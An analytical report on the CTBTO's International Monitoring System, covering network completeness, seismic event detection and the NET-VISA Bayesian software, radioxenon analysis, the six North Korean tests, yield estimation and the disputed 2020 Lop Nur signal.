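| Radionuclide | 80 | 73 | 0 | 7 | 95.5% (particles) |
| **All stations** | **321** | **293** | **8** | **20** | |
| Noble gas systems (at radionuclide stations) | 40 | 26 | 6 | 8 | 87.3% |

The CTBTO usually describes the network as more than 90 per cent complete, which is correct as a count of stations but leaves out the data those stations fail to deliver. Forty-five primary stations that deliver 88 per cent of their data provide about as much as 40 that deliver all of it, or four-fifths of what the treaty planned. The shortfall matters most for small explosions, which only the nearest stations may record.

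The hydroacoustic network is complete, but its availability is among the lowest of the monitoring networks. It has only 11 stations, so losing one would lower average availability by nine percentage points, and a broken seabed cable can take a long time to fix. The CTBTO has been preparing to repair a cable at Diego Garcia, in the Indian Ocean, and expected to send a ship in 2026.

Auxiliary seismic stations have the lowest availability, probably because of how they are funded under the treaty. A host country that already runs a large national network can maintain one more station at little extra cost, but developing countries without such a network often struggle. The European Union, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan have helped some of them. In 2025 two Indonesian stations and one in Kazakhstan started working again.

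#### Why the last stations are missing

Of the 20 stations that the CTBTO has not installed, only two are under construction. It is negotiating initial contracts for another five and has not started on the remaining 13. Remote sites cause engineering problems, but the CTBTO has already built stations in Antarctica and on small islands in the Pacific. The main obstacle seems to be political. In 2025, the CTBTO reported progress in states where little or nothing had happened before, and attributed it to political agreements and outreach.

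The treaty specifies where each station should be. The CTBTO's member states have approved changes to some of the coordinates, but the staff cannot simply move a station to a more willing country. Pakistan, for example, is supposed to host a primary seismic station and an infrasound station but has not signed the treaty. Legal arrangements are incomplete even among willing hosts. Only 50 of the 89 host states have signed an agreement on how the CTBTO may work at their stations, and 42 of these agreements are in force. The agreements exempt the CTBTO's equipment from taxes and customs duties. Without an agreement, customs may hold a spare part at the border while the station is down.

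Progress has become very slow, with the CTBTO certifying only two new stations between mid-2023 and the end of 2025. It has more room to improve the noble gas systems, 14 of which still lack certification. In 2025 it installed five systems from a new, more sensitive generation.

#### Testing the laboratories

The radionuclide laboratories are tested much like the OPCW's. Every year they analyse test samples, with separate exercises for particles and for xenon, and the CTBTO evaluates their performance. It also assesses individual laboratories between certifications, and in 2025 it completed assessments of those in France, South Africa and Britain. Fourteen of the 16 laboratories are certified for particles, but only five for noble gases.

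The treaty determines which laboratories belong to the network, so others cannot earn a place as they can at the OPCW. The CTBTO is also less open than the OPCW about the laboratories' results. Its 2025 report to member states says only that the participating laboratories "continue to produce good results".

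## How the International Data Centre turns signals into event bulletins

The International Data Centre in Vienna continuously receives recordings from the network's stations, and most of what arrives is noise. The centre has to detect when waves from distant events reached each station, work out which arrivals belong to the same event, and establish where and when it happened. Computers make a first estimate within hours, and analysts correct it over the following days. Measurements of radioactivity go through a separate, slower process.

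### Picking out a wave

Wind, traffic and ocean waves constantly shake the ground. The centre's software filters each recording to remove irrelevant frequencies, then keeps two running averages of the signal's strength, one over a short period and one over a much longer one. When a seismic wave arrives, the short average jumps while the long one hardly changes. If the ratio of the short average to the long one exceeds a fixed threshold, the software registers a detection.

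A low threshold catches fainter waves but also more noise. As many as 90 per cent of detections are false, according to *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013), which presents a newer program for the centre.

For each detection, the software measures the wave's arrival time, strength, direction and "slowness", which shows how steeply it came up through the ground. Waves from distant events travel deeper inside the Earth and arrive more steeply than waves from closer ones. Arrays are best at measuring direction and slowness, because a wave reaches each of their sensors at a slightly different time. *Seismic noise suppression* (2026) counts more than 30 arrays in the network, ranging from about 200 metres to 42 kilometres across. Twenty-six are in Eurasia and only one is in Africa.

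The software then has to identify the type of each wave. P waves squeeze and stretch the rock, while S waves shake it from side to side and travel more slowly. Either can also bounce off layers inside the Earth, so one event may produce a series of arrivals at the same station. Seismologists distinguish more than 100 types, but 14 account for the vast majority of the network's detections. If the software mistook an S wave for a P wave, it would put the event in the wrong place.

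### Grouping detections and locating the event

The network produces many thousands of detections a day, which the centre has to sort into groups with a common origin. Since 2001 it has done this with a program called Global Association, which divides the Earth's surface into a grid. For each cell, the program calculates when waves from an event there would have reached the stations, and looks for detections that fit. The same detection often fits several hypothetical events, so the program must then choose between them.

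A simplified example shows how arrival times determine a location. Suppose the Earth is flat and waves travel in straight lines at 8 kilometres per second. Station B is 1,200 kilometres east of station A, and station C is 800 kilometres north of B.

| Station | Arrival time |
|---|---|
| A | 12:02:05 |
| B | 12:02:05 |
| C | 12:01:15 |

The wave reached A and B at the same moment, so the event was equally far from both, on the north–south line halfway between them. It reached C 50 seconds earlier, so the event was 400 kilometres closer to C than to A. Only one point on the line fits, 800 kilometres north of the midpoint between A and B. This point is 1,000 kilometres from A. The wave needed 125 seconds to cover that distance, so the event happened at 12:00:00.

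A fourth station, 1,600 kilometres north of A, should also have recorded the wave at 12:02:05. If it recorded the wave three seconds late, no location would fit all four times exactly. The software would choose the location and time that minimised the overall mismatch. The wave travels 24 kilometres in three seconds in this example, so small timing errors matter.

Waves curve through the Earth at varying speeds, so the software uses tables of travel times, with corrections for particular stations. It has to estimate four unknowns, the event's latitude, longitude, depth and time, so three arrival times are not enough on their own. The directions and slownesses measured at the arrays help to supply the missing information.

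### Three automatic lists and a reviewed bulletin

The centre runs this process three times as more data come in. The first automatic list uses only primary seismic stations and hydroacoustic stations. The second list adds infrasound data and recordings the centre has requested from auxiliary seismic stations. The third list adds whatever has arrived since, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*.

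The published timings differ. CTBTO's *Data processing international data centre* gives two, six and twelve hours after an event for the three lists, and four to six days for the analysts' bulletin. By 2020, the lists were appearing after one, four and six hours. On the other CTBTO page, the bulletin is due within two days, which may be a target for when the treaty is in force.

Analysts are needed because the automatic lists are poor. Arora and colleagues found that the older system missed nearly a third of the seismic events in the relevant range of magnitudes, and that about half of the events it reported were spurious. An analyst corrects arrival times, adds waves that the software missed and deletes events that never happened. The analyst also has to fix cases where the software has split one large earthquake into several events or combined waves from two earthquakes into one event.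 According to the CTBTO's *Waveform data processing and analysis*, the review cuts the number of events that meet the criteria for further attention by about half.

The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin. An event enters it only if a minimum number of stations, usually three, recorded it well enough. Analysts keep confirmed events that fall short of this standard in a longer list. The standard limits their workload, because earthquakes become about ten times as numerous with each one-unit drop in magnitude. But a small explosion recorded by only two stations could be missing from the bulletin even though the centre has the data.

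States can find out how small an event the network could have detected at a given time. The centre's secure website has hourly maps of the seismic network's average and worst-case detection capability. *Interactive event detection assessment of the International Monitoring System* (Kvaerna, 2025) describes the method behind them. If a storm or a broken station has made the network less sensitive in some region, an empty bulletin is weaker evidence that nothing happened there.

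### NET-VISA: using silence as evidence

Global Association locates an event using the stations that detected it. But stations that detected nothing also provide information. If the program proposes a strong earthquake in Austria and the stations in neighbouring countries recorded nothing, the earthquake probably did not happen.

In March 2009 the CTBTO held a workshop on whether machine learning could improve its processing. Three computer scientists, Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth, then developed NET-VISA, a program that looks for the set of events that best explains all the detections and non-detections together. It relies on Bayes' rule:

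P(X | Y = y) ∝ Pθ(X) × Pφ(Y = y | X)

- X is a possible set of events, each with a time, location, depth and magnitude.
- Y stands for everything the stations might detect, and y for what they actually detected.
- P(X | Y = y), the posterior, is the probability of that set of events given the detections.
- Pθ(X), the prior, is the probability of those events before the program looks at the detections.
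- Pφ(Y = y | X) is the probability of getting exactly these detections if those events happened.
- θ and φ are the numerical settings of the two models, which the developers estimated from past data, and ∝ means "is proportional to".

The last probability in the formula takes account of stations that did not detect the proposed event. NET-VISA estimates how likely each station is to detect each type of wave from an event, given its magnitude, depth and distance. Suppose three stations each had a 90 per cent chance of detecting a proposed event, and none did. If their chances were independent, the probability of all three missing it would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. The program would therefore keep the event only if there were very strong evidence for it from other stations.

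NET-VISA cannot try every possible combination of events, so it starts by treating each detection as a P wave and proposing events that could have caused it. Then it alternates between reassigning detections to events and adjusting the events. To adjust an event, it tries 100 random variations in time, place, depth and magnitude, and keeps the best. Finally, it discards events that explain the data no better than noise would.

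#### Would it miss a test in an unexpected place?

The prior for an event's location draws on records of past earthquakes. Relying on those records alone could make the system miss a secret test, because a government might well choose a place where earthquakes are rare. The developers therefore based 99.9 per cent of the prior on the historical pattern and spread the remaining 0.1 per cent evenly over the globe, so that every point on Earth has some probability of an event.

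Good detections easily outweigh a low score for an unusual location. When the CTBTO ran NET-VISA on data from 2013, that year's North Korean test received a total score of 821.5, while its location score was only −12.7. A faint event with few detections has a much lower total, so an unusual location could matter more.

Sudderth told CBRNE Central that simpler tools would be enough for anyone who cared only about North Korea. He thought NET-VISA would be most useful for detecting a small clandestine test at an unknown site.

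#### What it has improved

Arora and colleagues compared NET-VISA with the existing system on seven days of data that they had not used to train NET-VISA. NET-VISA missed about 60 per cent fewer events without reporting more false ones. They treated the analysts' list of events as the truth, which probably favoured the existing system, because analysts had built the list by correcting that system's output. NET-VISA also found events that the analysts had missed but that denser regional networks, such as the one in the United States, had recorded.

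Later results from daily operations were similar. Between July 2018 and July 2019, NET-VISA found 86 per cent of the events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin and Global Association found 70 per cent, so NET-VISA missed fewer than half as many. More than half of the events on each automatic list were still absent from the bulletin. Some of those were real but too small to qualify, so the rate of false events was lower than the share absent from the bulletin.

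The improvement in the analysts' finished work is much smaller. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) reports that adding the program's suggestions increased the number of events on the analysts' full list by about 4.6 per cent. Analysts were already finding many of the events that Global Association missed. In an earlier three-day trial, analysts accepted 42 of 116 additional events that NET-VISA proposed, but only six met the standard for the bulletin. The program's main benefit may therefore be saving analysts time for difficult events.

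#### Sixteen years from workshop to approval

The CTBTO introduced NET-VISA cautiously, as a supplement to the older program. In July 2017, NET-VISA began producing its own list alongside the older program's. Since January 2018, all analysts have looked at its additional events after reviewing the older program's third list.

Replacing the older program was harder. *NET-VISA in Operational and Test Environments* (2023) reports that NET-VISA performed better but created some events that did not meet the centre's criteria, and that enforcing the criteria reduced its advantage. Experts also worried that an error during NET-VISA's weekly retraining could disrupt the centre's work.

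The developers responded by training NET-VISA on about ten years of data, so that it no longer had to relearn its settings every week. Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues tested this version on events from 13 May to 8 July (*Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*). The change made the program more stable, as intended, without reducing its accuracy. The new version found 78 per cent of the analysts' events, up only slightly from 77 per cent.

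In 2025 the member states' technical working group agreed that analysts should start from NET-VISA's list instead of the one from the older program, Global Association. The CTBTO announced the decision in its annual report for 2025, published in June 2026, but gave no date for the switch, so it is unclear whether analysts already use NET-VISA's list in their daily work.

Even NET-VISA receives only the detections, so it cannot recover a wave that never crossed the detection threshold. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) proposes a successor that works directly on the recordings and is meant to find faint events anywhere. Existing methods can find very faint events by matching a new recording with an old one, sometimes using a single station, but they need an earlier event from the same area, which a new test site would not have.

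### Separating explosions from earthquakes

Once the analysts have finished, software screens out events in the bulletin that are clearly natural. This gives governments a shorter list to examine, though the events on it are not necessarily explosions.

Depth is the simplest criterion, since nobody can place a bomb tens of kilometres underground. The delay between the direct P wave and one that first travels up and bounces off the surface helps indicate how deep the event was. If the event was 30 kilometres down and the waves travelled at 6 kilometres per second near the surface, the detour would be up to about 60 kilometres and the delay about ten seconds. At a depth of one kilometre, the delay would be only about a third of a second, and the two waves would be hard to tell apart. Depth can screen out many earthquakes, but it cannot distinguish a shallow earthquake from an explosion.

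For shallow events, the software compares the strength of the surface waves and the body waves, a method seismologists worked out in the 1960s. Relatively weak surface waves point to an explosion, partly because an earthquake usually moves rock over a much larger area.

This test is less reliable for small events, including the small explosions that a state would be most likely to try to hide. Their surface waves fade into the background noise before they reach most stations. Explosions produce weaker surface waves than earthquakes of the same magnitude, so theirs become undetectable first. An analyst who sees no surface waves may therefore be looking at an explosion or at an earthquake too small for the test. The difference between explosions and earthquakes also tends to narrow at low magnitudes.

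Seismologists can learn more about a small event from nearby stations. At high frequencies, explosions tend to produce weaker S waves relative to P waves than earthquakes do, but the pattern varies with the local rock. Another approach reconstructs how the rock deformed at the source. EarthSky describes a mathematical model of this kind from the Australian National University and Los Alamos National Laboratory. One of the model's developers considered it more or less fast enough for real-time monitoring.

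The Vienna centre is working on similar calculations for its expert technical analysis, a more detailed study of individual events provided for in the treaty. In 2025 it also worked on software that compares a new event's recordings with those of earlier events. A close match with a known mine blast, for instance, would suggest that the new event was also a mine blast rather than a nuclear test.

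### Tracing xenon back to its source

If the seismic data indicate an explosion, the centre still needs radioactive material to prove that it was nuclear. Xenon may be the only such material that escapes from a well-contained underground test.

A xenon detector draws in air for several hours, removes moisture and other gases, and concentrates the tiny amount of xenon that remains. It then measures the radiation from the xenon. Many detectors count only cases in which an electron and a gamma ray or X-ray appear at almost the same instant, as they do when the radioactive xenon decays. This excludes most natural background radiation.

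Four forms of radioactive xenon are useful for monitoring, and they decay at very different rates.

| Isotope | Half-life |
|---|---|
| Xenon-131m | about 12 days |
| Xenon-133 | about 5 days |
| Xenon-133m | about 2 days |
| Xenon-135 | about 9 hours |

Analysts compare the amounts of these isotopes to distinguish an explosion from a power reactor. A reactor runs for months, so the long-lived isotopes accumulate while the short-lived ones decay about as fast as they form. An explosion produces its fission products almost instantly, so fresh gas from a test contains relatively more of the short-lived isotopes.

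The comparison becomes harder with time. After three days, about two-thirds of the xenon-133 remains but less than half a per cent of the xenon-135. A detector far from the test may therefore find only xenon-133, with no other isotope to compare it with. The ratios also depend on when the gas escaped, because radioactive iodine trapped underground keeps decaying into xenon.

#### Why medical isotopes get in the way

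Many hospital scans use technetium-99m, which comes from the decay of molybdenum-99. Most producers make molybdenum-99 by irradiating uranium in a reactor for several days and dissolving it soon afterwards. Dissolving the uranium releases xenon, some of which escapes through the plant's chimney.

Xenon from medical isotope plants resembles the xenon from a bomb much more closely than a power reactor's does, because the plants' uranium has undergone fission for days rather than months. The plants also release it repeatedly, in quantities that can exceed the leak from a well-contained test. A station downwind may therefore detect xenon isotopes in suspicious proportions when no test has taken place.

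One remedy is for the producers to record how much xenon they release and when, so that analysts can subtract their contribution. CTBTO's *2026 NDC Workshop* lists the use of such data among the topics for a CTBTO workshop on noble gases in Freiburg in March 2027, along with screening methods, uncertainty and machine learning. The CTBTO has studied the xenon background for almost two decades and still has basic questions of interpretation to resolve.

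#### Running the weather backwards

Analysts use weather records to work out where a detected gas might have come from. A computer model starts with the air at the station during the hours of sampling and follows it back in time. For each place and hour, it estimates how much of any gas released would have reached the detector. The result is usually a broad area that grows with each day the model goes back, because small errors in the wind data accumulate.

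Several samples can narrow the area. If two stations detected xenon, a single source must lie where its gas could have reached both. If another station detected nothing, analysts can rule out places from which the wind would have carried a measurable amount to it. They can then check whether a seismic event occurred inside the remaining area at a time that fits the detections. A match links the gas to the event, but a medical isotope plant in the same area may still be the source.

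National experts can run such calculations themselves. In December 2025 the CTBTO released a faster, more stable version of its modelling software, WEB-GRAPE.

### How the data reach every signatory

Stations send data to Vienna over a closed network of satellite, mobile, internet and land links. The centre uses the same network to send raw data and results to member states. In 2025 the network carried an average of 36 gigabytes a day. It was available 96.6 per cent of the time, below the contractor's target of 99.5 per cent, mainly because of long power cuts and maintenance at some stations. Excluding those stations, availability would have been 99.6 per cent.

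Signatories can also use a secure web portal. Many have a National Data Centre, which receives the data and advises its government on them. Experts there can combine the network's recordings with data from their own country's stations. This independent analysis is a check on the secretariat, but only for states with people who can do it.

The CTBTO tries to widen access by supplying a free software package called NDC in a box. In 2022 it launched a programme to help every signatory use the data. By the end of 2025, 17 states had established or revived a national centre through the programme and 19 had received equipment. The new centres in 2025 were in Somalia and Latvia. Centres also need people with expertise in seismology, and the CTBTO is still assessing how much the new centres use the data.

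National centres also practise with simulated or selected events. The programme for their December 2026 workshop in Montevideo includes the first results of that year's exercise, in which they analyse an event using both the network's data and their own. Outside scientists have more limited access. At the end of 2025, 60 researchers in 13 countries had active contracts giving them free access to specific data.

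### Why member states supply the software

Some of the software in the Vienna centre comes from member states' own monitoring programmes. The United States has donated versions of the Geophysical Monitoring Software it is developing for its National Data Centre. The CTBTO uses them as the basis for modernising its seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound processing, and adds the components it needs. Norway's NORSAR contributed a new interface for the maps of detection capability and 20 years of historical data. The CTBTO develops its main infrasound software with France's national centre.

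The arrangement makes practical sense. Few organisations need software for monitoring nuclear tests worldwide, so the CTBTO can hardly buy it ready-made. The donors have already paid to develop tools for their own analysts, and much of the American software meets the CTBTO's requirements without major changes. The donors also benefit if the CTBTO and their national centres use compatible systems.

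But a government that distrusts the United States might suspect that American software hides or misplaces certain events. The CTBTO lets other states examine this software before adopting it. Experts from 25 national centres tested the American-made interface for analysts in a trial that ended in July 2025. According to the CTBTO, a further round in 2026 covered the latest version and LocOO3D, a new program for locating events. A government that still distrusts the code can analyse the raw recordings with different software.

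## What the network found in North Korea, and a 2020 signal it could not explain

North Korea has declared six nuclear tests, all at Punggye-ri in the north-east of the country. The monitoring network detected all six, including the first, in 2006, when only about 60 per cent of the network was operating. The CTBTO's *Detecting Nuclear Weapon Test Explosions* gives an overview of these detections, and the table adds figures that the CTBTO published after each test. The area of uncertainty is the ellipse on the map within which analysts were confident the explosion had taken place.

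| Test | Magnitude | Stations contributing | Area of uncertainty | Radioxenon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.1 | 22 | 880 km² | Found in Canada after two weeks |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.52 | 61 | 265 km² | None |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.9 | 96 | 181 km² | Found in Japan and Russia after about 55 days |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.85 | 77 | 214 km² | Inconclusive |
| 9 September 2016 | 5.1 | over 100 | – | – |
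| 3 September 2017 | 6.1 | 134 | 109 km² | None |

The dashes are there because CTBTO's *September 2016 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2016), published within days of the fifth test, gives neither an area nor a xenon result.

In 2013 the centre in Vienna gave member states data on the explosion before North Korea announced it. They received the analyst-reviewed bulletin about 38 hours after the explosion, well within the treaty's limit of 48 hours from the end of that day.

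### Why the locations became more precise

Between 2006 and 2013, the area of uncertainty around the estimated location of North Korea's tests shrank to just over a fifth of its earlier size. CTBTO's *2013 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2013) attributes the greater precision to the extra stations, but the 2013 explosion was also stronger, so more of the existing stations could record it.

A rough calculation separates the two effects. According to CTBTO's *Initial Findings On The DPRK's Announced Test* (2009), the network had 89 seismic stations at the time of the first test and 130 at the second. By the third it had 160, 1.8 times as many as in 2006. Over the same period, the share of stations that recorded the explosion rose 2.4-fold, from a quarter to nearly three-fifths, so analysts had about 4.3 times as many recordings. If the stations' timing errors are independent, the area of uncertainty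 should shrink by the same factor, to about 206 square kilometres, compared with the actual figure of 181.

On this estimate, the added stations account for somewhat less than half of the improvement, and the stronger signal accounts for the rest. Their share could be larger if the new stations were more sensitive than the old ones, or closer to North Korea.

The network hardly grew after 2013, so the later tests help to check this. The explosion of January 2016 was about as strong as the one in 2013, but analysts used fewer stations and the area was larger. In 2017 a far stronger explosion reached 131 seismic stations, and the area fell to 109 square kilometres. All the areas were below 1,000 square kilometres, the most the treaty would allow inspectors to search. But because the 2017 explosion was so strong, its figure does not show how precisely the network could locate a small one.

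### Two confirmations out of six

The seismic recordings could not show that the explosions were nuclear. But two weeks after the first test, in 2006, the network's station at Yellowknife in Canada, 7,500 kilometres from the test site, detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas.

At the time of North Korea's first test in 2006, the CTBTO had only ten systems for detecting noble gases. By the second test it had 22, some of them near North Korea, and it expected to detect any xenon sooner than in 2006. It found none, and more detectors cannot help if the gas stays underground.

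On 12 March 2013, a month after North Korea's third nuclear test, the CTBTO reported that no station had detected radioactive noble gas attributable to the explosion. On 23 April, it announced that two stations, at Takasaki in Japan and Ussuriysk in Russia, had detected radioactivity consistent with the test. CTBTO's *2016 DPRK Announced Nuclear Test* (2016) puts the detection at around 55 days after the explosion, which would be about 8 April.

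Wind can carry gas from North Korea to Japan in a few days. The xenon had therefore probably stayed inside the mountain for weeks before it escaped, perhaps through cracks or a tunnel that workers had reopened. By then most of it had decayed. After 55 days, less than a thousandth of the original xenon-133 would remain, compared with about 4 per cent of the longer-lived xenon-131m. Because the two decay at different rates, their ratio helps analysts estimate a sample's age.

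The CTBTO's overview now describes the 2013 xenon as confirming nuclear fission, which is a stronger claim than the original announcement made. Fission happens in reactors too, so the link to the test also depends on the age of the gas and the wind direction.

The xenon results from the later tests were less useful. After the January 2016 test, several stations recorded radioactivity that could have come from it or from another source. The CTBTO detected no radioactivity from the 2017 test or the more than 30 aftershocks that followed by April 2018, according to CTBTO's *September 2017 DPRK Nuclear Test* (2017).

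The network has independently confirmed that two of the six explosions were nuclear. For the other four, governments rely on North Korea's announcements and the size of the explosions. A state could conceivably fake a very small test with a few hundred tonnes of conventional explosive, but faking the 2017 explosion would have required something like 100,000 tonnes.

A study in *Science* identified 1,399 earthquakes around the Punggye-ri test site between 2008 and 2025, according to Yeni Şafak's *North Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* (September 2026). The earthquakes became more frequent after the 2017 explosion, as faults in the damaged rock began to move. Analysts would have to distinguish any new small test from these earthquakes.

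### From magnitude to yield

The CTBTO publishes an explosion's magnitude but not its yield. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) points out that the treaty makes no provision for calculating yields, and whether an explosion violates the treaty does not depend on its yield. Seismologists outside the CTBTO do estimate yields.

For this they need a formula such as the one for the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan:

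mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y

where Y is the yield in kilotons. The 2009 test had a magnitude of 4.52. Subtracting 4.45 leaves 0.07, and dividing by 0.75 gives 0.093 as the logarithm of the yield. The yield is therefore 10 to the power of 0.093, or about 1.2 kilotons.

Yao's *North Korea Nuclear Tests* gives a yield of 7.7 kilotons for the same explosion, plus or minus 2. His figures come from a 2018 study on which he was first author. The table compares them with results from the Kazakhstan formula.

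| Test | Yield from the formula (kilotons) | Yao's estimate (kilotons) | Depth of burial (Yao) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 0.3 | 0.5 | – |
| 2009 | 1.2 | 7.7 | 690 m |
| 2013 | 4.0 | 13.5 | 490 m |
| January 2016 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 700 m |
| September 2016 | 7.4 | 18.0 | 790 m |
| 2017 | 158 | 109 | 770 m |

Part of the gap arises because the old, cold rock under Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves well, while the hotter rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of their energy. The Nevada formula gives 5.5 kilotons for the 2009 test, more than four times the Kazakhstan result. Neither formula was made for North Korea, and seismologists have no North Korean test of independently known yield to calibrate a formula for it.

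Burial depth also affects an explosion's measured magnitude. The explosion vaporises and crushes the nearest rock and pushes the rest outwards, leaving a cavity. Deeper down, the weight of the overlying rock resists this more, so the cavity is smaller and the explosion sends out weaker waves at the frequencies that determine its magnitude. Engineers in Nevada usually buried a device at about 120 metres times the cube root of its yield in kilotons. That rule gives about 240 metres for 7.7 kilotons, and the 2009 device was almost three times as deep. For the 2017 test it gives about 570 metres, much closer to the actual 770.

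This fits the overall pattern, since the formula falls furthest short for the 2009 test and does not fall short at all for 2017. But it falls short by about the same factor for 2013 and January 2016, even though the 2016 device was 210 metres deeper, so depth cannot be the whole explanation. Differences in how agencies measure magnitude may also contribute. The CTBTO's value for the 2017 test is 6.1, while the Science study used 6.3. A difference of 0.2 changes the Kazakhstan formula's result by a factor of almost two.

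A yield estimated from magnitude alone can therefore be wrong by a factor of several. This made little practical difference for the North Korean tests, because nobody doubted that large explosions had occurred. It matters much more when a signal is so weak that seismologists cannot agree on whether it came from an explosion.

### The allegation about 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said that China had used decoupling to hide its testing and was preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of breaking its obligations as a signatory of the test-ban treaty.

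The same day, Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's executive secretary, replied that the network had detected no event on that date consistent with a nuclear test explosion, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this result.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave more details at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. He said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event at 09:18 Greenwich Mean Time, about 720 kilometres away at Lop Nur, China's nuclear test site. In a second statement, Floyd said that the network had detected two very small events 12 seconds apart at that time (CTBTO, 2026). Both were far smaller than the roughly 500-tonne explosions it can identify, so these data alone could not establish the cause.

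Osugi finds it unclear why the CTBTO did not report the two events until 11 days after its first statement. The most likely reason is that DiNanno had given a date and Yeaw then gave a time, which told analysts exactly where in the recordings to look. The two statements are compatible on a close reading, because analysts cannot call an event consistent with a nuclear test if it is too small to interpret. But the first statement sounded as if it cleared China, and Rodgers and Bermudez cited it in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* to support their own finding of no sign of a test. The CTBTO should have explained from the start that it could not rule out a small explosion.

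China's foreign ministry spokesman, Lin Jian, called the accusation "completely groundless" and said the United States was inventing a pretext to resume its own testing. President Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries.

### What the recordings can support

At the Hudson Institute, Yeaw said the data did not fit a mining blast or an earthquake, and that there was very little possibility of anything but an explosion (Ammon News, *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*). Later in February, he told the Conference on Disarmament that US experts had compared the signal with past explosions and earthquakes (Financial News, 2026).

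NORSAR, the Norwegian seismological institute, also found the signal and agreed with part of this. The compressional waves were strong relative to the shear waves, as expected from an explosion. But small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially in recordings from a single good station. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology and verification, said he saw no strong conclusive evidence either way (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

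Seismologists can do much better with a larger event. On 27 February 2022 an event of magnitude 4.8 occurred close to the test site, producing waves more than 100 times as large as those from an event of magnitude 2.75. Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk (2022), in *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake*, compared recordings of it from across central Asia with those of earlier earthquakes in the region and of past nuclear tests, and found that they resembled the earthquakes more.

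Even the location of the 2020 event is uncertain. Yeaw placed it at Lop Nur, but Osugi estimates that the coordinates in the CTBTO's statement are well over 100 kilometres from the test site. NORSAR said that nobody could locate the epicentre precisely. Errors of tens of kilometres are plausible for such weak signals, so the CTBTO's coordinates neither rule out the test site nor show that the event happened there.

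#### Was the second jolt a collapsing cavity?

An underground explosion leaves a cavity, and its roof may fall in soon afterwards. In the 2017 North Korean test, a second event followed the explosion by 8.5 minutes, at about the same place and two magnitude units smaller. The CTBTO later found growing evidence that it was a collapse. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) mentions that the two jolts in 2020 could also have been an explosion and a collapse, or else two earthquakes.

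*China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, published by the German think tank SWP in August 2026, goes further and treats the double signal as an explosion followed by a collapse. It says the signal matches neither natural earthquakes nor typical mining blasts. The CTBTO's coordinates give this reading little support, because they put the two jolts about 59 kilometres apart and a cavity can only collapse where the explosion made it. The signals were weak, so the true locations may be closer together, but the collapse remains a hypothesis, and SWP itself calls the evidence inconclusive. SWP also reports that national monitoring stations recorded the event. If governments published those recordings, independent seismologists could locate the two jolts more accurately.

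#### Other searches

Rodgers and Bermudez, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, compared satellite images of Lop Nur's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020. They saw no significant activity or change, but they consider the result inconclusive. China may have used another part of the site or finished digging before March, and a deep explosion of this size would not necessarily disturb the surface.

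They also searched public earthquake catalogues and found a magnitude 4.1 event that evening, local time, about 200 kilometres from the test site. This was almost certainly the event listed in the CTBTO's bulletin at 10:38 Universal Time, more than an hour after the disputed signal.

The most thorough published search of the network's own data is the seismologist Ivan Kitov's *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (2026). Kitov used waveform cross-correlation, which matches new recordings with those of earlier events. In previous experiments, this technique had added 50 to 70 per cent more events that met the bulletin's standard.

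Kitov used 76 past events from the region as templates. He had only a date from the news and did not know its time zone, so he searched three days of data. The program found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Two-thirds of the 30 fell between 06:00 and 15:00 Universal Time, and most were in places with a history of seismic activity. Kitov took the timing as a hint that most of the events came from open-pit mines and other industry. No analyst had reviewed the list, and he did not single out any event as a likely test.

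His templates limit what this search can show. They came from bulletins going back only to 2003, seven years after China's last declared test, so none of them was a known nuclear explosion. The program could have missed a blast in a new place, or one whose waves didn't resemble any template. Recordings of old tests at the same site might make better templates. Liang cites a 2020 report by two specialists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, who thought that such templates could reveal an underground explosion of a few tonnes or less.

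Kitov's study also shows that tremors of this size are common. The CTBTO's bulletin lists more than 5,000 events in the wider region between 2003 and 2025, yet it is complete only down to about magnitude 4.0. If the number of earthquakes rises tenfold with each one-unit drop in magnitude, there should be about 18 times as many above 2.75 as above 4.0. Finding one on a particular day is therefore weak evidence of a nuclear test. The US accusation would be much stronger if other intelligence had pointed to that day first, but Yeaw declined to say whether his government had such intelligence.

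### How decoupling widens the range

For a magnitude of 2.75, the Kazakhstan formula gives a yield of about 5 tonnes of TNT, and the Nevada formula gives about 36. Both yields are far outside the range of explosions for which seismologists devised the formulas. Still, other estimates fall in or near the same range. NORSAR calculated 3 to 15 tonnes, according to Osugi, and the State Department's figure is 10 tons, according to SWP. All these figures assume that the explosion was in close contact with the surrounding rock.

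In a decoupled test, the hot gas expands into the empty cavity, so its pressure is lower when it reaches the wall, and it crushes and moves much less rock. If the cavity makes the explosion look F times smaller than it is, the formula becomes

mb = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ (Y/F)

The table applies this to a magnitude of 2.75. The factor for tunnels comes from conventional explosions that Kitov cites. The other factors come from a 2012 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which Liang summarises.

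| Setting | Decoupling factor F | Yield behind a magnitude of 2.75 |
|---|---|---|
| No cavity | 1 | about 5 tonnes |
| Long, tunnel-like cavity | 5–10 | 27–54 tonnes |
| Cavity in hard rock | 20–40 | 110–220 tonnes |
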